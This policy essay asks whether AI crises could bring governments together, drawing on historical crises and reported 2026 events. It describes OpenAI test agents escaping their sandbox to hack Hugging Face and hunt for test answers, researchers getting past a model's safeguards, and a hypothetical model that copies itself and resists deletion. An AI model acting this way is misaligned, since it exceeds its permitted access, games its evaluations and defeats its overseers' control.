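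1. Framing: whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as a threat they share.
2. Legitimate authority: whether someone can decide quickly and others accept the decision.
3. Institutional pathways: whether laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist for turning the decision into action.
4. Aligned incentives: whether enough of the important players want the reform to last after the emergency.

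They also describe the kind of crisis most likely to have lasting results. It is undeniable, harms all the major powers equally, and happens in a field that already has trusted experts and institutions for coordination. These features largely match the four factors, since undeniable harm makes a common framing easier, trusted experts have legitimate authority, existing institutions provide the pathways, and equal harm aligns incentives. The features are easier to test than the factors because an observer can look for them soon after an event.

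It is less clear how the factors combine. Chatham House says that strengthening any of them will help, but also that the response to the 2008 crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at once. If a response needs all four, strengthening one achieves nothing while another is missing, but three cases are too few to show whether all four are necessary.

### Eight conditions

The wider set of historical cases suggests four more conditions: accepted attribution, an affordable remedy, verification, and leaders who gain from agreeing. In the definitions below, "main powers" means the states whose refusal would make an agreement nearly pointless, such as the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962 or the United States and China today.

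| Condition | Present if |
|---|---|
| Undeniable harm | No main power disputes that the event happened and was serious |
| Symmetric harm | Every main power suffered comparable harm or narrowly escaped it, and none gained an advantage |
| Trusted expertise | The main powers accept the technical judgement of the same specialists |
| Existing institution | The main powers already belonged to a body, or had already held talks, that dealt with the problem |
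| Accepted attribution | The main powers accept the same account of what caused the event |
| Affordable remedy | Every main power could adopt the proposed rule without giving up something it considers vital |
| Verification | Each side could detect a serious violation in time to respond, without exposing unrelated secrets |
| Leaders who gain | Each main power's leader has a political or strategic reason to want the agreement |

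The next table marks each condition as present (Y), partly present (P) or absent (N) in nine crises. The first four crises count as successes because the main powers responded to each by accepting a new common rule within three years.

| Crisis | Undeniable harm | Symmetric harm | Trusted expertise | Existing institution | Accepted attribution | Affordable remedy | Verification | Leaders gain | Grade |
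|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | Y | Y | P | Y | P | Y | Y | Y | 3 |
| Ozone hole | P | P | Y | Y | P | Y | Y | Y | 3, later close to 4 |
| Chernobyl | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | 3 |
| Financial crisis | Y | P | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 2, carried out through 1 |
| Hiroshima | Y | N | P | N | Y | N | N | N | None |
| Great Depression | Y | Y | N | P | N | N | Y | N | None |
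| Covid-19 | Y | Y | N | Y | N | P | P | N | 3, without the US |
| WannaCry | Y | Y | P | P | P | N | N | N | 1 |
| Anthrax letters | Y | N | P | Y | N | N | N | N | 1 |

Only two conditions completely separate the successes from the failures. Every success had an affordable remedy and leaders who gained from it, and no failure fully had either. Trusted expertise comes close to separating them. All four successes had an existing institution, but so did the failures after Covid-19 and the anthrax letters, so an institution may be necessary but is clearly not enough. Verification helps only when governments want a deal. In 1933 anyone could look up a country's tariffs and exchange rate, but the London conference still failed.

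Undeniable harm does not distinguish the successes from the failures, since every failure had it. Symmetric harm, which Chatham House emphasises, does no better. It was fully present in three failures but only one success, and Chernobyl barely touched the United States. Even if the financial crisis scored Y, as Chatham House would score it, symmetry would be about as common among the failures as among the successes. Shared harm gives governments a reason to want the problem solved, but each may still want the others to bear the burden.

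### What nine cases can show

The two conditions that work best are also the easiest to read into past cases once the outcome is known. After governments sign an agreement, it seems obvious that they could accept the sacrifices it required. Yet a year before Khrushchev accepted the partial test ban, it would have looked like too great a sacrifice for Moscow. Independent evidence supports some of the other scores. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from the Montreal Protocol before they signed it, and Washington rejected the germ weapons protocol before anyone posted the anthrax letters.

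Hindsight affects Chatham House's own scores too. It says the institutions behind the Covid-19 response weren't strong enough to act, because the WHO was already weak and lacked enforcement powers. But the WHO had binding regulations and an emergency committee, whereas the G20's leaders had never held a summit before November 2008 and the Financial Stability Board still cannot compel anyone. In January 2020, many observers would probably have said health had stronger institutions than finance.

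Whether some crises led states to cooperate is also debatable. The anthrax letters, for example, would count as one that did if they were the main cause of the UN's 2004 resolution on keeping biological and other weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

A feature could also match the outcomes by luck. If a coin toss decided whether a feature was present in each case, the feature would match the outcomes of nine cases once in 512 tries, on average. Historians can think of hundreds of features, and someone who tried 500 would expect about one perfect match. With three cases, one random feature in eight would match.

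The cases are also not a random sample. People remember crises that led to famous treaties or spectacular failures, and forget those that changed little. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", noting that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. These examples may show that such change needs a crisis, but they don't show how often a crisis leads to it, because looking back from institutions to their causes leaves out the crises that produced none. Chesterman adds that the slow climate crisis has led to little action despite fairly clear scientific agreement.

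The closest systematic evidence concerns natural disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries' experience of floods, storms and other hazards from 2007 to 2011 with changes in their disaster policies up to 2015. Countries that had more disasters, or more severe ones, did not improve their policies more than others, and the weak relationship was slightly negative. Because 63 of the 85 countries reported improvement, someone who studied only the worst-hit countries would have found many reforms and might have credited the disasters, although other countries did at least as well.

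The study uses governments' own scores of their progress and concerns national policies on familiar dangers, so it cannot rule out that an unprecedented AI disaster would have more effect. But it counts against the general expectation that a worse disaster brings more reform. Chile and Japan had disasters of similar severity relative to their own histories, yet Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none.

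Two studies reach different conclusions about how disasters affect rival states. In *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) found that between 1900 and 2010, sudden disasters shortened the time until rivals' next military dispute. They think leaders who handle a disaster badly become more aggressive abroad to distract the public. The effect was most common where countries had serious internal unrest and several rivals. *Avalanches and Olive Branches* studied earthquakes in two long rivalries and found that the earthquakes could improve relations, because public sympathy made it harder for leaders to stay hostile. Routine violence between the rivals weakened that sympathy.

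The larger study is a better guide to what usually happens, and the smaller one shows how an exception can happen. They measure different things, since rivals can quarrel more and still sign an agreement, as the superpowers did in the 1960s. Neither study covers accidents caused by people. Americans might sympathise with Chinese victims of a Chinese company's AI, but they would be less forgiving if that AI caused a blackout in Ohio.

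### Applying the conditions to AI

Setting the tests before an event can reduce the influence of hindsight. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) collects examples from other fields. WHO rules require governments to report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Similar triggers could determine whether an AI incident was serious, but not whether a leader would gain from an agreement.

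*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them, or 57%, to malicious actors. A large crisis may not resemble these smaller incidents, but based on them, misuse looks at least as likely a cause as malfunction. The paper also warns that someone who wanted to keep restrictions on AI in place could cause incidents on purpose. If governments suspected this after a real accident, they would be less willing to accept findings about its cause.

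### An engineered pathogen

Suppose a small group uses an AI model to design a virus that spreads around the world. Neither the United States nor China could keep it out, and both already want to prevent terrorists from getting such weapons. Specialists from the two countries also know one another. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes continuing unofficial talks that cover the risks of combining AI with biology.

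Attribution would probably be the main obstacle. Governments still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and here investigators would also have to show that an AI model had helped. The best evidence might be chat logs on a company's servers in one of the two countries. An accident at a state laboratory would be harder to resolve than a terrorist attack, because the government responsible would have a reason to hide it. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran with 119 officials and experts, in which a pandemic began with an accidental release.

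Governments would probably limit who may use a model's biological abilities and who may order synthetic DNA. They could apply both limits to the public while their leading companies kept building stronger models, so the race would continue. Models that anyone can download would be more contentious, since the developer cannot check who uses them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2023 Chinese government document that calls for making AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms. China might therefore be unwilling to accept a ban on publishing such models.

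### An attack on power or banking

In another set of RAND exercises, players acted as the American president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack that nobody could trace. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. An earlier *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs. Players wanted very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that retaliates against China before learning that AI agents were responsible will struggle to get China's help afterwards.

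The players also thought the government would rely on the owners of the affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. Four short games with volunteers are not enough to predict what a president would do, but they suggest that a lot could depend on the first few days.

An attack on banks is more likely to lead to agreement than an attack on a power grid. Financial losses spread across borders within hours, and American and Chinese regulators already meet and use common standards. A blackout in one country could leave the other unaffected. Chatham House thinks infrastructure and economic crises offer the best chance of cooperation if they hurt all major powers alike, but that states can coordinate more easily on narrow, technical crises than on broad disruption. Few crises would frighten both governments and still be narrow enough for specialists to handle.

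Each government would probably make its own banks and power companies strengthen their defences and keep manual backups. The two governments might also promise not to attack each other's banks. They would be less likely to limit AI hacking tools, because the attack would have shown how well those tools work.

### A failure of a widely used model

A faulty update could make a popular model give wrong answers to hospitals and banks in dozens of countries for two days. Governments could discuss this more calmly than an attack, since no state would have struck another or gained a weapon. The developer's records would probably reveal the technical cause, but settling blame could still take years because, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out, it may be unclear whether to attribute harm to the system or to its user, owner or manufacturer.

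An AI incident would probably harm either the United States or China much more than the other, since American and Chinese businesses mostly rely on their own countries' models. If an American model failed, Beijing might see an opportunity to promote Chinese ones. Countries that depend on foreign models would have the strongest reasons to act, but they have the least influence over the developers.

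Bank regulators score the largest banks, and a score above a threshold automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Regulators could score AI models in a similar way, by how many vital services depend on them, and require those services to keep a second supplier. European financial rules also group incidents that have the same root cause, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Under such a rule, a thousand small failures of one model would count as one large failure. The United States and China could each adopt these measures without a treaty, and none of the measures would limit how capable a model may become.

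### A military accident

If an American or Chinese autonomous drone misread a manoeuvre and sank the other country's patrol boat, both governments would fear a war. They have a precedent for a narrow agreement. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, says this took a year of "grinding diplomacy", though the promise probably required little of either government, because neither was planning to give a machine that decision.

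The side that fired would struggle to prove that the sinking was an accident, because it would have to hand over software and records that could reveal how its other weapons work. A rule that a person must approve every shot would also be hard to verify, because a software update could remove the person the day after an inspection. Political sympathies matter too. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they support its cause.

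Sisson, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, proposes that the United States and China work to prevent military AI crises and protect civilians if one happens. A direct line between commanders would help in a crisis without limiting anyone's weapons, so the two governments could probably agree on it quickly. They might also ban a few especially dangerous uses of military AI. They would probably keep developing the weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis.

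### A loss of control that engineers contain

Suppose a model copies itself to thousands of outside computers and resists deletion for a week before engineers remove it. Neither government wants an AI system that nobody controls, and people in both countries have already warned about this risk. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese standard that tells companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Their collection of statements shows that concern exists on both sides, but not how common it is, because they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe travelling to China that spring to discuss loss of control with their Chinese counterparts.

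Harm is easy to deny when engineers contain it. The chief executive of Hugging Face has wondered publicly what would have happened if his company had not disclosed the July intrusion, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The column also argues that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously but need to be persuaded that AI safety is not a way of holding China back. If the United States asked China to slow down after an American company's accident, the request could look like an attempt to do so.

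A deeper objection comes from NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, which doubts that China would keep an AI agreement. It argues that technology races are about politics, and that the United States and China want different world orders and see AI as a means of getting them. If so, an accident would not remove their reasons to race. The United States and the Soviet Union had an equally deep conflict in the 1960s and still reached agreements, but those agreements did not end the arms race, so this history only partly answers the objection.

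The two governments might agree to report escapes and set standards for the environments in which companies test models. Of the five scenarios, this one gives them the most direct reason to limit development itself. They would accept such limits only if both came to doubt that they could control what they were building, and a successful clean-up might convince them that they could.

### How far the nuclear and financial analogies hold

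The historical cases come mostly from fields where a state owned the dangerous technology or had long supervised the firms that used it. Chesterman observes that in AI a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, though states still have great power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. Finance is a closer analogy because banks are also private, but in 2008 the banks needed public money to survive, which gave governments unusual influence over them. An AI company that caused a crisis might still be rich enough not to need such help.

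The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker because AI models are software, so a thief can copy a stolen one any number of times. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports that a common proposal is to control advanced chips in place of uranium. Chips are physical and few companies make them, and Mauricio Baker argues in one of the works that this could make verification about as manageable as in past nuclear agreements. But chips emit no radiation, so a hidden data centre is harder to detect than nuclear material. Chip controls might stop someone from training a dangerous model, but they would do much less to stop people from using it once its weights had leaked, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

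Speed is a problem for both analogies. Basel III came 27 months after Lehman Brothers failed, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety came eight years after Chernobyl. If a new generation of models arrived every six months, a rule written as quickly as Basel III would be four generations late. The Montreal Protocol is a more useful precedent, because its members can tighten limits without negotiating a new treaty. But they always knew which chemicals they were limiting, while AI regulators would have to keep revising which abilities they consider dangerous.

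Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because a difference between two fields can show which policies will not transfer. For example, the IAEA tracks material that inspectors can weigh, so an AI agency using the same methods would have little to measure except hardware. Researchers cannot derive reliable odds from history because, as Hatz notes, the nuclear age happened only once and they cannot rerun 1945 with a different American offer.

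## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

AI incidents alarmed governments in 2026, but none came close to the scale of Chernobyl. The year's events can therefore test only whether a near miss is enough to bring states together, not whether a severe crisis would. A government's decision may also follow an incident without resulting from it. The incident is more likely to have been the cause if the decision was not already planned, if officials named the incident as their reason, and if the same government had refused something similar before.

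### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On the weekend of 11 and 12 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during an OpenAI test of how well several models could hack with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to stay in an environment without internet access, but they found a way out and went looking for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

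Hugging Face noticed the attack first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but that it did not know which model was involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on 21 July. For about a week, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign state or a test that had gone wrong, and it found out because OpenAI, the company responsible, came forward.

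The damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models its users download, and OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

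Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. A ban on such models might have slowed the investigation.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty let the test continue. After the intrusion, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some large training runs and the release of its next model, Astra, and tightened its monitoring. It also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate independently. In August it described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the world.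 By then, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### Mythos and the export controls

Governments were already alarmed before July. That spring Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company said it was too dangerous to release widely. Unlike the intrusion, Mythos frightened people by doing well what its developers had tested it for. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had urged banks to prepare for attacks.

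The first responses were national. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security that, among other things, set up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information on software vulnerabilities. Ten days later his administration barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and had been on sale to the public for three days. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone.

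Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, attackers could easily find elsewhere anything the order denied them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could weigh against it.

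Some observers suspected another motive. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a vague phrase that could fit either explanation.

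The controls count at best as the first grade of coordination, parallel national action, because no other government took similar steps. They showed that a government can take a frontier model offline within hours, but they applied equally to British and Chinese users. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the decision "simply cartoonish". Allies who learn that Washington can cut off their access overnight have more reason to build their own models or use China's, which makes a common policy harder to reach.

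The American government's first response to the Hugging Face intrusion was mild by comparison. A narrow gap in one model's filters had led to an immediate ban, but when agents broke into another company, the White House was monitoring the situation, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. Part of the reason may be legal, since rules written for products can miss dangers that arise before release. Export controls apply to what a company supplies to foreigners, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The EU's reporting rules may not cover that model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

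### Congress and the states

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors probably had most of it ready, which would fit Kingdon's account of policy windows. In August the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena.

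The Senate took longer to respond. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the intrusion, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Both cited Hugging Face. The same week Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that the lawmakers also seemed to be responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation two days earlier, so it is hard to say how much of this the July intrusion alone would have caused.

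Letters and bills are weak evidence that rules will follow. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safe, but Congress did little about it. A children's online safety bill, also bipartisan, has stalled repeatedly.

### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks stalled. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them and that it seemed uninterested. By May 2026 this had changed. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), officials told the Los Angeles Times shortly before Trump visited Beijing that the two sides had quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel because both were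 alarmed by Mythos.

At the May summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks between their governments. Bessent said the talks would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Reuters reported that the first meeting would take place in September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These are political commitments, so they belong in the second grade.

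Of the year's events, this one best supports the idea that alarm can change what a great power wants. The same administration had earlier shown little interest in the same dialogue, and its officials gave their reason at the time. But the officials were anonymous, Sullivan was defending his own policy, and governments like to have something to announce at a summit.

Chinese state media and commentators also said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China recruited dozens of countries for a new AI organisation in July, according to Asia Times. The dates do not fit this well, because Trump agreed to the talks two months before those countries signed. Fear of losing the race may still have made Washington keener to go ahead.

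The Hugging Face intrusion can't have done much to bring about the incident channel, since officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May. The intrusion was also unlikely to sway China, because an American company's agents had attacked another company based in the United States and done modest damage. Mythos worried both governments because it threatened both, which is closer to symmetric harm than anything that happened in July. Carnegie expected Chinese models to match Mythos's abilities soon, so each country's banks would be exposed to the other's models and to anyone who misused them.

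Rivalry continued alongside the talks. In early September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models through distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. China rejected the accusation about two weeks before the summit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

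Even supporters of the dialogue did not want it to negotiate limits. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, policy on freely available models and Chinese access to American models. They want each side to send technical experts along with senior officials so that the talks do not stall as they did in Geneva. Such a dialogue might last longer because it asks for little, but it would not address the race itself.

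Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not mention this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

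If Bessent described it correctly, the agreement covers far more than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But the White House put that promise in writing at the time. The new agreement has no text, so nobody can say whether a person must approve each shot or only switch the weapon on, and a later government could deny that the agreement existed. It falls just short of the second grade because the two states did not jointly announce a common aim.

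### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July, within hours of Hugging Face's disclosure, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the organization will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the founders, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela.

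Eight more countries had joined WAICO by early August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The 37 members together have nearly half of the world's population. The United States is not a member, and most members have little advanced AI of their own.

The founding agreement is a treaty, which puts WAICO in the third grade, higher than anything else governments did about AI in 2026. The organisation will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. But the form of the agreement can mislead, because none of WAICO's priorities restricts what a Chinese company may build. Those priorities are to train people and share technology with developing countries, match AI suppliers with customers, and support the UN's work.

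The 2026 incidents cannot have caused the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), because Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), which also reports Li's proposal. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the countries of the Global South. WAICO could still matter in a crisis, because China will already have an institution in which it is the leading member. If the United States relied on a separate group of allies, the two powers might respond to the same disaster through rival bodies.

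### Three appeals in November

France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call belongs to the second grade because it is a joint declaration.

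The Paris Call is more modest than earlier declarations, although it came after a year of much more alarming news. It has fewer countries than the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which 28 countries supported, including the United States and China. It also has fewer companies than the commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its companies promised less. In Seoul, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

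Some of those that did not sign could join later. France launched a similar Paris Call on cybersecurity in 2018, and the United States joined it in 2021. The new promise to share alerts may also be useful, because companies will learn of most incidents first. But the signers decide for themselves which incidents count as serious, and the convention that followed Chernobyl has a similar gap.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in June 2023, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI in August 2025. In September 2025, an American official told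 the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. Unless that position changes, the General Assembly could pass a framework that doesn't bind the country where most frontier AI companies are based. Guterres's call is a proposal for now and has no grade.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the last of the three appeals on 30 November. He wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Whereas the senators had reacted to something that had already happened, Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human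 direction.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact there would reach the countries that the Paris Call missed. It would also need both to agree, which usually means milder wording. In Britain, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A national law would need only Parliament's consent. If the G20 fails to agree, Britain may have neither international principles nor a law of its own.

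### How much the incidents caused

The table compares the main steps with what was already in place when OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

| Step in 2026 | Grade | What it limits | What came before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export controls, June | 1 | Access to two models, for 18 days | The whole episode |
| WAICO, July | 3 | Nothing | A proposal a year earlier, and the signing |
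| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | 2 | Nothing | The May agreement to talk, and discussions about a channel |
| Shenzhen talks, November | Below 2 | Nothing in writing | The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons |
| Paris Call, November | 2 | Nothing. Signers promise some testing and alerts | Broader declarations in 2023 and 2024 |
| Guterres's framework, November | None yet | Nothing yet | UN panel and dialogue, created in 2025 |
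| Manchester Compact, November | None yet | Nothing yet | Britain's turn to chair the G20 |

The intrusion most clearly affected American lawmakers and the AI companies, whose employees published their letter on pacing a week after the disclosure. Internationally, it may have drawn attention to the November appeals and made the September talks more urgent, but most of these steps grew out of earlier plans. Mythos is more likely to have changed a great power's policy. A demonstration of what AI could do therefore did the most to get Washington and Beijing talking, more than the July accident.

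This is encouraging in one way, since nobody had to be hurt before the two governments started to talk. But countries can also see from a powerful capability what they stand to lose by falling behind, and Washington reacted to the same models by denying foreigners access to them.

### Public opinion before and after

Even before the incidents, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72% of voters preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up. In October 2026, after the incidents, AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, published a survey with a similar finding, titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

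Fear of extinction may have grown more. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In the 2026 poll reported by The Express Tribune, about two-thirds saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Much of the gap could come from the wording. YouGov asked people how they felt, while respondents to the later poll judged a risk, and a person can consider a risk moderate without worrying about it much.

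Even polls with identical questions could not separate the effect of the July intrusion from that of Coxon's resignation, which came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and drew a far larger audience than most news about computer security. If opinion on the pace of AI has been stable since 2023, it cannot explain why governments did not act until 2026. The incidents may have done more to make politicians notice voters' existing view than to change it.

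### Talks without limits

Optimists can point to how quickly Washington and Beijing acted. After the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet leaders took eight months to agree on a hotline. In May, Trump and Xi made a first agreement to talk, and in September they followed it with a channel for AI incidents, with no confrontation in between. They discussed AI at all three of their meetings that year. If a frightening new model was enough to start this process, the unnamed chief executive who thought only a disaster like Chernobyl would move governments was at least partly wrong.

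Pessimists can reply that nothing the two governments agreed requires either to build a model more slowly, let foreign inspectors see it, or stop if it proves dangerous. Rivals usually agree to talk first, because they give up so little by talking. The only measure that stopped a frontier model was an American order against an American company, and it lasted 18 days. The Paris Call also attracted fewer countries than the declaration of 2023 and fewer companies than the commitments of 2024.

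The pessimists are right about what governments had agreed by early December. That may not predict what comes next, because only a few months had passed, and even Basel III took more than two years. But if the companies are right about how soon their models could automate AI research, governments have less time than they had with banking, and an agreement in 2029 could come too late even if it were quick by the standards of diplomacy.

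The incident channel will provide an early test. In July OpenAI made its role public a day after connecting its agents to the attack, but it had strong reason to contact a company that was already investigating. The harder case is an escape that only the developer knows about and that would embarrass its government. If Washington or Beijing uses the channel to report such an escape, the other will get information it could not get otherwise. The channel will achieve little if the two governments use it only to complain about each other's companies.

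## Whether a recoverable crisis would come first and be read correctly

The AI incidents of 2026 did no lasting damage, but nobody knows whether people will be able to recover from the first severe AI disaster. Even if they can, governments may draw the wrong lesson from it. Either failure would stop the crisis from uniting governments.

### Why smaller disasters might come first

People can do great harm with AI long before any system can permanently escape human control. A criminal who wants to shut down a water company needs only a good hacking tool, and such tools are spreading. In March 2026 CyberScoop quoted Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, as warning that once freely available Chinese models match the then-leading American ones, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" will be able to find software flaws like an elite researcher. In June an international alliance of intelligence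 agencies warned that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away, as Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*.

A crisis could start without anyone intending harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that people should expect serious failures in systems that are both complicated and tightly connected, because one fault sets off others before anyone understands the first. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, describes an AI version in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, in which a group without the best models loses control of its agents and they attack a poorly protected service such as the water or food supply.

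If recoverable disasters are more likely than unrecoverable ones, a recoverable one will probably come first. For example, if recoverable disasters have a 20% chance of happening each year and unrecoverable ones have a 5% chance, there is about an 80% chance that the first disaster would be recoverable.

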